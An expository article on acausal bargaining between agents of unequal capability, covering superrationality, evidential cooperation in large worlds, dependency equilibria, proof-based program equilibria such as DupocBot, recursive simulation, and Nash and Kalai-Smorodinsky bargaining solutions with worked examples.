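# Bargaining without contact between agents of unequal capability

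## What it means to bargain without contact

Acausal bargaining is the idea that two agents who can never communicate may still reach an agreement and keep it, because each can work out something about what the other will decide. It belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The relation between such agents is called acausal interaction, in which each agent's choice bears on the other's through similarity or prediction rather than through a signal. The agents might be two copies of a computer program on separate machines, or two civilisations so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. The simplest cases involve equals. When one side owns more, predicts better or commits earlier, it becomes unclear whether a bargain exists at all and who benefits from it.

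### Two identical programs

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. The dollar payoffs below come from *Metamagical Themas* (1985), by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
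| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats both players as programs with the same source code. If they are deterministic and get the same input, they must return the same output.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects. Neither copy can affect the other, so a causal reasoner treats the other's move as fixed but unknown, with some probability p that the other cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p on average. Defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger by 1 + p for any p. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets $1 instead of the $3 it would have received if both had cooperated.

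Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes. A copy can be sure that its twin will make the same choice, so cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) also conclude that the agent should cooperate, but for a different reason. Their agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best, given that the twin computes the same function. They compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other.

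EDT and functional decision theory differ in how they treat correlations that have nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent following the simplest form of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, since the lesion neither computes nor predicts her decision. An EDT agent can therefore bargain with a distant partner whenever its choice is evidence about the partner's, while a functional agent can do so only if the two share a computation or one of them models the other's. Nobody has fully worked out what it means for one agent's decision to depend on another's in this way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) can represent the twin's policy as a consequence of the agent's own only by treating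 the arrows of a causal graph as logical, which would require a formal theory of logical causality.

Defenders of causal decision theory accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause one. Whatever the twin did, the cooperator would have gotten more by defecting, even if the two moves are certain to match.

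Much of this dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 to have the same structure as the twin dilemma. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave a second box, which holds $1,000. Agents who take only the closed box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and some add that it may be rational to become disposed to take one box even though the act remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent decides, so the reward is open to anyone.

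Most philosophers have not accepted the argument. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30 per cent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent only one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. The case for acausal bargaining therefore depends on a minority view. A causal reasoner that knows someone will copy it tomorrow does have reason to bind itself today to cooperate, because the commitment will cause the copies to cooperate as well. But this reasoning applies only to copies made after the commitment, so it gives no reason to cooperate with a stranger in another part of the universe.

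### From copies to similar agents

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. He wrote to each asking for a one-letter answer, C or D, and scored it against each of the other nineteen answers using the payoffs above. If all sent C, each would get $57; if all sent D, each would get $19. He argued that ideal reasoners who face the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The only possible outcomes are then all C and all D, and all C is better. He called reasoners superrational when they take into account that the others are reasoning in this way too.

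Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and forecast, nearly correctly, that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then defected, as though his final choice were not also evidence of what the others would do. Two of the cooperators gave reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One would rather be cheated than cheat, and the other did not want to appear in print as a defector. Hofstadter's argument depends on the players thinking alike, and the experiment shows that twenty bright people given the same letter may not. It cannot show that superrational reasoning is mistaken, since hardly anyone used it.

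The players need not be exactly alike for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose they make the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating earns more when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, the figure in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the averages are $2.70 for cooperating and $1.40 for defecting. At 80 per cent, the figure in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), they are $2.40 and $1.80. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 to a lone defector and nothing to a lone cooperator. With those payoffs, cooperating earns more on average when q is above 50.05 per cent.

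Agents bargaining without contact have to reason alike. Oesterheld imagines near-copies who differ in a childhood memory or in the typeface of the letter they receive, and he expects their choices to correlate almost as closely as those of exact copies. The correlation weakens as the differences start to affect how the agents think about the problem. He argues that goals are largely separate from reasoning, because agents who want very different things can use the same decision procedure. Trade depends on his being right about this, because agents who reasoned alike only when they also valued the same things would have little to exchange.

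### Acausal trade and evidential cooperation

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality has much use between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, so he applies it to the rest of the universe. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason much as humans do but whom nobody here will ever observe. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of these agents because doing so is evidence that they promote yours. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosted some of the research, uses the newer name in its *Overview* and does not count ECL among its current priorities.

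One of his examples shows where the gain would come from. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. It can achieve one more unit of its own goal, or use the same effort to produce 100 units for agents elsewhere who value other things, such as art. A distant agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and of neglected suffering. Each can help the other's cause with little effort. If their reasoning is similar enough, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second one helps too.

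In acausal trade, in the usual sense, agents use detailed knowledge of each other, perhaps including source code, to model each other, and each adopts a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. This risks a regress, since A must work out what B will do, which depends on what A will do, and so on. Work on program equilibrium, where programs read each other's code, shows that some pairs can avoid the regress. Oesterheld classes superrationality as the special case in which the agents' similarity directly links their decisions, so neither has to model the other. He therefore recommends superrationality to humans, while writers mostly discuss acausal trade for superintelligent AI systems.

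Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. To know what its own cooperation reveals about a similar but non-identical agent, a party to ECL must work out what that agent would conclude in its somewhat different situation, while the other agent tries to do the same in reverse. Neither can settle its conditional probabilities first and then choose the best act, because settling them already involves some of the choice. For instance, a commitment to respond in a certain way may change what it is reasonable to infer. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this difficulty with his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. If Treutlein is right, ECL and acausal trade differ in how much modelling the parties do, and skill at prediction matters in both.

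The requirements are also much the same. The parties must care about what happens in places they will never see. An agent that cares only about its own experiences, or only about not doing wrong itself, gains nothing from help in another galaxy. Both sides must also stand to gain from the exchange, so each must be able to identify what the other (or others like it) values, be able to provide some of it, and lose less by giving than it gains by receiving. Oesterheld describes an imaginary species, the Namuhs, whose bodies could not exist under our physical laws. We could not help someone who cares only about Namuhs, however closely their reasoning resembles ours. Lastly, the parties' decisions must be linked, through either similarity or prediction, because otherwise an agent that gives has no reason to expect anything in return.

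### Where the bargaining comes in

Identical programs have nothing to bargain over. By Hofstadter's calculation, if both cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars. This rises steadily from $1 when p is 0 to $3 when p is 1, so the same choice of p is best for both. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers agents who may not know which of several copies they are. He notes that agents who follow identical strategies cannot profit at each other's expense, but agents who are not identical can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. Armstrong does not analyze this negotiation. He assumes that the parties have an agreed method of dividing the gains, and grants that his theory is incomplete without one.

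Bargaining theory describes such a disagreement with three concepts. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the agents' joint actions could produce. In the dilemma above, these are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), plus the averages that the agents can reach by randomising. The Pareto frontier is the part of that set where neither agent can get more without the other getting less. Here it consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 5) to (3, 3) and one from (3, 3) to (5, 0). The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the agents get if they make no bargain, and the obvious candidate is (1, 1), the result of mutual defection.

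Suppose that A and B are no longer copies, and that A favours a deal in which B always cooperates while A cooperates half the time. A averages $4 and B $1.50. Both do better than the $1 they would get without a deal, and the deal lies on the frontier, so no other deal is better for both. Yet A gains $3 and B only 50 cents, whereas full cooperation would give each a gain of $2. B can favour the reverse deal for equally good reasons. When A and B were copies, symmetry ruled out both lopsided deals. Without that symmetry, they need another reason to settle on one deal, and each must find it without contacting the other.

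Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem of this kind, though he concedes that the agents do not actually bargain and each acts on its beliefs about the others. He gives three reasons for using this model. First, cooperators have to arrive at some compromise. Second, a rule that rests on plausible axioms might serve as a Schelling point, an answer that separate agents each pick because it stands out. Third, given the parallel with acausal trade, imagined negotiation may belong in an agent's reasoning about what others will do. The disagreement point is the weakest part of the model, because it is hard to say what would count as failed talks when there are no talks. Treutlein's natural default is that all agents pursue their own values, but he leaves the question open. To explain why agents would stick to the chosen point, he uses dependency equilibria, which are patterns of linked choices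 in which each act is best given what it reveals about the others.

### Capability and influence

"Capability" covers several advantages that can affect such a bargain differently. Resources are what an agent can spend on its own goals or on someone else's, and they help determine the feasible set. The power to predict is the ability to work out what another agent will do, by simulation or by reasoning from general principles. The power to commit is the ability to fix one's future conduct so that later news or temptation will not change it. An agent can have any of these without the others. A rich civilisation may be unable to simulate anybody, and a ten-line program with public code may commit perfectly but cannot predict anything.

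Influence, meaning how far one agent's choice bears on another's, need not rise with capability or resources. A pocket calculator that shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 is excellent evidence of what a supercomputer would return. Extra money does not strengthen the link between two copies of the same program either. If one copy has ten times as much to give, both still run the same code, and the difference in wealth could weaken the link by leading the richer copy to reason differently.

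An agent can lose its influence over others by getting better predictions of what they will do. Oesterheld imagines a game with twenty similar players in which cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. On the way to post a "C", one player meets a postal worker who can forecast the replies almost perfectly and who reveals that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence of what the others will choose, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Nearly all of the others defect because the postal worker has told them all the same sort of thing.

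Commitment can protect the players here, but only if they commit before hearing any forecast. A player who resolves to cooperate at that point has reason to think that similar players have done the same. If the player made the same resolution an hour later, after the talk with the postal worker, it would be just as firm but would provide almost no evidence about anyone else.

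## How reasoning alone can hold a bargain together

Distant agents have no court to enforce a bargain and no later dealings in which to punish a cheat. Each will keep its side of the bargain only if doing so looks best given what it believes about the other. For agents of equal ability, keeping the bargain can look best in two cases. First, their choices may be correlated, so that one agent's cheating would be evidence that the other cheats too. Second, each may examine how the other decides and cooperate only if it finds that the other will.

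### Correlated choices

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. Holding the other choices fixed makes sense if the players choose independently, but it ignores any link between agents who reason alike. Spohn (2007) proposed a different test in *Dependency Equilibria* to show how cooperation in a one-shot dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it.

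In the prisoner's dilemma, such a distribution consists of four numbers that add up to 1. Let a be the probability that A and B both cooperate, b that only A does, c that only B does, and d that neither does. With Hofstadter's payoffs, A can expect:

- 3a / (a + b) dollars if it cooperates
- (5c + d) / (c + d) dollars if it defects

Here a / (a + b) is the probability that B cooperates given that A does. B's expectations have the same form, with b and c swapped. Suppose that a is 2/7, b and c are 1/7 each, and d is 3/7, so that the players make the same choice five times in seven. Each player then expects $2 from either action, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

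Mutual cooperation for certain (a = 1) is harder to check, because c + d is then zero and the formula for the value of defecting is undefined. The definition handles this with limits, as *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains. It requires a sequence of distributions that give every action some probability and approach the one being checked. Let a be 1 − 1/r and d be 1/r, and let r grow. At every step cooperating is worth $3 and defecting only $1, because a player who defects can infer that the other has defected too. Mutual cooperation therefore satisfies the definition.

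In a different sequence, where the rare departures from cooperation were always by one player alone, defecting would be worth $5. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so the bargain depends on each player believing that if they defected, the other would too, although neither actually defects. Mathematically, this belief would be enough to sustain cooperation. Whether two real agents should hold it depends on how similar they are.

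The players need not think that they affect each other. In *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus keep the usual assumption that the choices are causally independent and drop only the assumption of probabilistic independence. This distinguishes dependency equilibrium from the better-known correlated equilibrium, in which players respond to a shared signal such as a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers ignoring the signal assumes that everyone else will still obey it. Defecting is then better for that player whatever the signal, so correlated equilibrium gives only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

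Spohn traces the dependence between players to causal contact in their past. The parties to ECL have never had such contact, so Treutlein needs another source of dependence. He suggests that similar decision procedures might count as an abstract common cause.

He also extends the concept to agents who are unsure what others value or can do. Each agent knows only its own type, which consists of its values and circumstances. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type does what is best on average given its beliefs about the other types, treating their choices as independent of its own. In his model of ECL, this means that everyone pursues their own values and ignores everyone else.

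Treutlein then proves a folk theorem, named after an older result about repeated games. A plan that assigns an action to each type is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Spohn had shown this for two-player games. In the proof, either everyone follows the plan, with probability 1 − 1/r, or everyone plays the Nash equilibrium. An agent that departs from the plan can infer that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium too, so it can expect no more than its Nash payoff, which is at most what it gets under the plan. As r grows, the distribution approaches the plan.

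One of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of player. Each player can produce either 3 units of value for its own type and none for the other, or 2 units for each. With only one other player, universal cooperation is worth 4 units to each player, but acting selfishly is worth at least 4.5, because even a selfish player has the same values as the other half the time. With ten other players, universal cooperation is worth 22 units and universal selfishness 18, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Each player still gives up 1 unit of its own production by cooperating, but it can expect 5 more units from the others if they all cooperate too.

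If the players' choices are independent, however, Treutlein shows that only the Bayesian Nash equilibria remain. He also concedes that his model goes too far in assuming that all players have the same beliefs about how their actions are linked. Something would have to make those beliefs agree, and one of his suggestions is that the agents simulate each other.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses his CliqueBot as its simplest example. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects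 otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn $3 each. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that owner earns at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot would be little use to agents who cannot communicate. It defects against a program that behaves identically but is written slightly differently, so the programs' owners would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Distant agents also have nobody to give them each other's code. They would have to work out enough about each other's decision procedures themselves and respond to what the other does rather than how its code is written.

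DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described in 2022, responds to its opponent's behaviour. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues use, the proofs are in ordinary arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. Everything provable in this system is true, so DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates if k is large enough.

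It is less obvious what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to bring back the regress that threatens acausal trade. In fact, the two programs cooperate whenever k is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot. Leaving the limit on length aside for now, the argument runs as follows:

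1. The system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code, since a DupocBot that finds a proof of P cooperates.
2. Arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P is true".
3. Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
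4. By step 1, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. That conclusion is L itself, and the steps above have just proved it. So L is provable, and by step 3 so is P.

Both copies find the proof and cooperate. They avoid the regress because one finite argument covers both of them, so neither has to trace what the other thinks about what it thinks.

Real programs can do only a limited search, so the proof also has to fit within k symbols. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in 2019. It works because writing down k takes only about log k symbols, so the proofs involved grow much more slowly than k. Critch assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues show that the argument still works if the number of steps is polynomial in the length, and they prove that this holds for their own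 system. The theorem establishes that some value of k is large enough but doesn't give that value.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The work settled how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect.

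When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. This follows from a symmetry between the programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The proof system treats the two words alike, so making the same swap in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the words in both programs therefore swaps the actions they take. In this match, the swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

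For large k, the full set of results is as follows, with the row program's action and payoff first.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both cooperate: 3, 3 | defects, cooperates: 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | cooperates, defects: 0, 5 | both defect: 1, 1 |

Two CupodBots defect against each other, although each would cooperate by default. Löb's argument applies to them as well, but here it proves that they defect. The bottom left and top right cells matter for bargaining between equals because one program gets $5 and the other nothing, even though both can search equally far and differ only in what they do when they find no proof.

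The behavior of such programs is hard to predict by intuition. Critch and his co-authors also described DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. If DIMCID found the proof it was looking for, it would defect, and the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would be true because DIMCID does not cooperate. By Löb's theorem, that proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does.

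Some cases remain open. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition lets it take advantage of programs that always cooperate. When its opponent also searches for proofs, however, PrudentBot has to prove that one of the opponent's searches will fail. Such a proof may be longer than the search itself, and nobody knows whether it fits within the same limit of k symbols. Two PrudentBots cooperate if it does and both defect otherwise.

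### Simulation that ends at random

An agent could also find out what another will do by simulating it. But if two agents do this to each other, A simulates B simulating A, and neither ever finishes. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a solution that Oesterheld published in 2019, a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move in that simulation.

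When two FairBot programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations inside simulations. The chain has a chance ε of stopping at every level, so with ε at 5 per cent it is about 20 levels long on average. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, who both cooperate. A program that always defected would earn $5 in the 5 per cent of cases where FairBot cooperates without running a simulation and $1 otherwise, for an average of $1.20, compared with $3 for cooperating.

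Kovarik and colleagues study a variant in which both players watch the same simulation. Suppose first that a device shows them one simulated round of the prisoner's dilemma, and that the simulated players see nothing before they choose. The real players still defect. Because they have seen a simulation, they know that they are real and that their choice can no longer influence the other player's.

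In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players also have the device, and so do the players they watch. Each time players use it, there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that it fails to run another simulation and they have to choose at once. The deepest pair therefore chooses first. The pair above sees what they did and then chooses, and so on up to the real players, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. No player can tell which level it is on.

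Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. With a 1 per cent chance of refusal, a player about to choose has a 1 per cent chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched. If it defects and is real, it earns $5. If it is simulated, the players above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff will be $1. Defecting therefore earns $1.04 on average, compared with $3 for cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, where the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

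Recursive joint simulation and superrationality both lead to cooperation in a game that the real agents play once, but for different reasons. Superrational players observe nothing of each other, whereas in recursive joint simulation a player cooperates because the other may be watching. If the player is in a simulation, its choice causally affects what the real players do later. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, while superrationality requires a minority view of Newcomb's problem. Recursive joint simulation does require that the players can't tell a simulation from reality and that both use the same device to run it. Agents without contact have no shared device, so they would have to simulate each other separately, as FairBot does.

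For such agents, proofs may take much less computation than nested simulations. A simulation has to reproduce the other agent at every level, including that agent's own simulation of the first. A proof can refer to all of this in a few symbols, and Löb's argument shows how to resolve the circularity without working through each level. Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, has a six-line proof. But an agent gets this advantage only if it already knows what kind of argument to look for. DupocBot searches blindly through every proof of up to k symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues call computationally impractical. They work out what their programs do by reasoning about them, without running the searches.

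### Many possible bargains

All of these results show that a bargain can hold once both sides expect it, but not which of the usually many possible bargains to expect. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is a dependency equilibrium for every equal payoff between $1 and $3, including the $2 in the example above. Other games generally have the same problem. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the Nash equilibria of a typical game, which are isolated points, with its dependency equilibria, which lie on an algebraic surface of many dimensions.

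Unequal bargains can also be equilibria. In the deal described earlier, B always cooperates and A does so half the time, which gives A $4 and B $1.50. In the simplest version of the game this is not a dependency equilibrium, because A earns more in the cases where it defects and so would not be willing to cooperate in the others. But if the agents can choose a randomised policy as a single action, as in Treutlein's bargaining model, his folk theorem covers both this deal and its reverse. Under recursive joint simulation, any feasible pair of average payoffs above $1 can also be an equilibrium if the chance of refusal is small enough. For example, one agent might insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. With a 1 per cent chance of refusal, that would give it about $3.20 and the other about $2.70.

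Agents who expect different bargains can lose all the gains from cooperating. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time if it can prove that B always cooperates, and defects otherwise, while B's program does the same with the roles reversed. Neither program ever cooperates more than half the time, so neither can find the proof it needs. Both defect and earn $1, though each agent would have accepted an equal split if it had been sure of getting one.

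Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence that cooperation can prevail over defection. They looked for equilibria among eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. In some equilibria both sides always cooperate, in others both always defect, and in one they both cooperate 11/18 of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. The population became fully cooperative from every random starting mix. But distant agents who choose once have no such history to learn from. The test also used a symmetric game, where full cooperation gives both sides the same payoff, so it cannot show how agents would settle a dispute over shares.

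Hofstadter's own argument selects an outcome only when the players are in identical positions. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, show how it fails in the Battle of the Sexes. Two people each choose between a boxing match and the ballet, and they get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose boxing, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. Both can accept that they will choose alike, but the first then concludes that both should choose boxing, and the second that both should choose ballet.

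*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrational play to asymmetric games. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still be true if either had chosen differently. An outcome is then impossible if some player could have guaranteed itself more by choosing another action. Fourny removes all such outcomes, recalculates what each player can guarantee among those that remain, and repeats. If exactly one outcome survives, he calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

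In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself $1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where someone gets nothing. With those gone, cooperating guarantees $3, which rules out mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is all that is left, and the argument never relied on the players being alike. One of Fourny's asymmetric games has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
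|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. Among these three, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium, (5, 6). The row player would prefer (8, 5), but the method rules it out without negotiation.

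Fourny proves that there is never more than one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for everyone. That is more than the folk theorems provide, but some games have no such equilibrium. Fourny reports on 12 million games with three actions per player, of which about 9 million had one. Where it exists, it can leave one player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, which is a drawback in a bargain. The method also uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so it treats a gain of 1,000 like a gain of 1. It therefore cannot take into account that one agent may be able to help another a great deal while giving up little.

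Fourny's method also gives no answer in the Battle of the Sexes, the kind of dispute over shares that Hofstadter's argument could not settle. The method does not allow ties, so the two outcomes in which the players miss each other need slightly different payoffs. However one breaks the ties, the elimination soon leaves only the two outcomes in which the players meet. Each player can then guarantee itself 2 by choosing its favourite event. Neither outcome gives both players 2, so the next round removes both outcomes.

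## Dividing the gains when resources are unequal

Agents who reason alike may own and want different things, and then they can't rely on symmetry to decide how to share. Oesterheld gives an example with three similar players who own cakes. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Each player sends one box to each of the others before receiving anything, and they can't talk. All three would gain if player 1 ended up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. If player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry, she can expect some vanilla in return, but she can't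 work out how much from the similarity between them.

The players need a rule that picks a single outcome from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. Each can apply such a rule alone, but it helps only if the others use the same one. Among rules with plausible axioms, Treutlein favours simple ones that economists have already found, because distant agents are more likely to have found them too. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology rather than a result in game theory.

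### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It picks the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If two parties get u₁ and u₂ from a deal and d₁ and d₂ without one, the rule maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), and neither gain may be negative. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

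- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the outcome.
- Anonymity: if the parties swap places, their payoffs swap too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become impossible but the chosen one does not, the choice stays the same.

The second axiom matters because utility has no natural unit. Doubling all of one party's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the highest product. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the first axiom can be replaced by individual rationality, the requirement that the parties do better than they would without a deal. Agents who accept the other axioms therefore don't have to assume in advance that they will find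 an efficient deal.

Models of how people bargain also lead to the same solution. In one, two parties take turns making offers, with some risk at each step that talks break down. As that risk approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Distant agents can't make offers, so Treutlein can only hope that the result carries over. Nakayama (1988) came closer to their situation in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, which derives the solution from a single decision by each of two players, given three conditions on their beliefs about each other. Distant agents would still need a reason to hold such beliefs.

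Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing one of Nash's four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a monotonicity axiom leads to a different rule. Their rule picks the point on the Pareto frontier where both parties receive the same fraction of their ideal gains. A party's ideal gain is the most it could get from any feasible outcome. Under the monotonicity axiom, if new outcomes become possible that raise one party's ideal gain and leave the other's unchanged, the first party must not end up with less.

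Treutlein prefers Nash's rule, partly because it gives more weight to values that several players share. Suppose three players must divide one unit of surplus between a goal that two of them share and the third player's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the players' gains, and because the shared gain appears twice in that product, the shared goal gets two-thirds. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution, though he grants that Nash's fame and the solution's age may explain some of this.

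### Alice, Bob and the poorer side's stock

Treutlein adapts an example from Armstrong in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Either can spend units on Alice's values or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob has diminishing returns, so x units spent on his values in one place are worth √(2x) to him. The first half unit is worth 1 to him, but it takes another 1.5 units to add 1 more. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own values, which gives Alice 10 and Bob √10, or about 3.16.

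The Nash solution follows in four steps:

1. Let x be what Alice spends on Bob's values and y what Bob spends on them. Alice then gets 15 − x − y, and Bob gets √(2x) + √(2y).
2. For any given total, Bob gets the most if x and y are equal, because his returns diminish separately in each place. Writing s for √(2x), Alice gets 15 − s² and Bob gets 2s.
3. Their gains are 5 − s² and 2s − √10, so the rule maximises (5 − s²)(2s − √10).
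4. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3s² − √10·s − 5 = 0, so s is about 1.92.

Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's values, and Bob spends his remaining 3.15 on Alice's. Alice ends up with 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob ends up with 3.84, a gain of 0.68.

Now suppose Alice has 1,000 units. She gets 1,000 without a deal and 1,005 − s² with one, so her gain is still 5 − s². Bob's gain doesn't depend on her stock either, so the calculation gives the same gains as before. Alice has a hundred times as much to offer, but she still spends only 1.85 units on Bob.

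If Alice has 10 units and Bob has only 0.5, Bob gets exactly 1 without a deal. In the solution, s is about 0.61, and Alice's gain falls from 1.31 to 0.13 and Bob's from 0.68 to 0.22. In general, Alice receives about 63 per cent of Bob's stock and spends an amount of her own equal to 37 per cent of his stock on his values. Bob's stock limits the deal because it is all he can offer her. Alice's stock would become the limit only if it were less than 37 per cent of Bob's.

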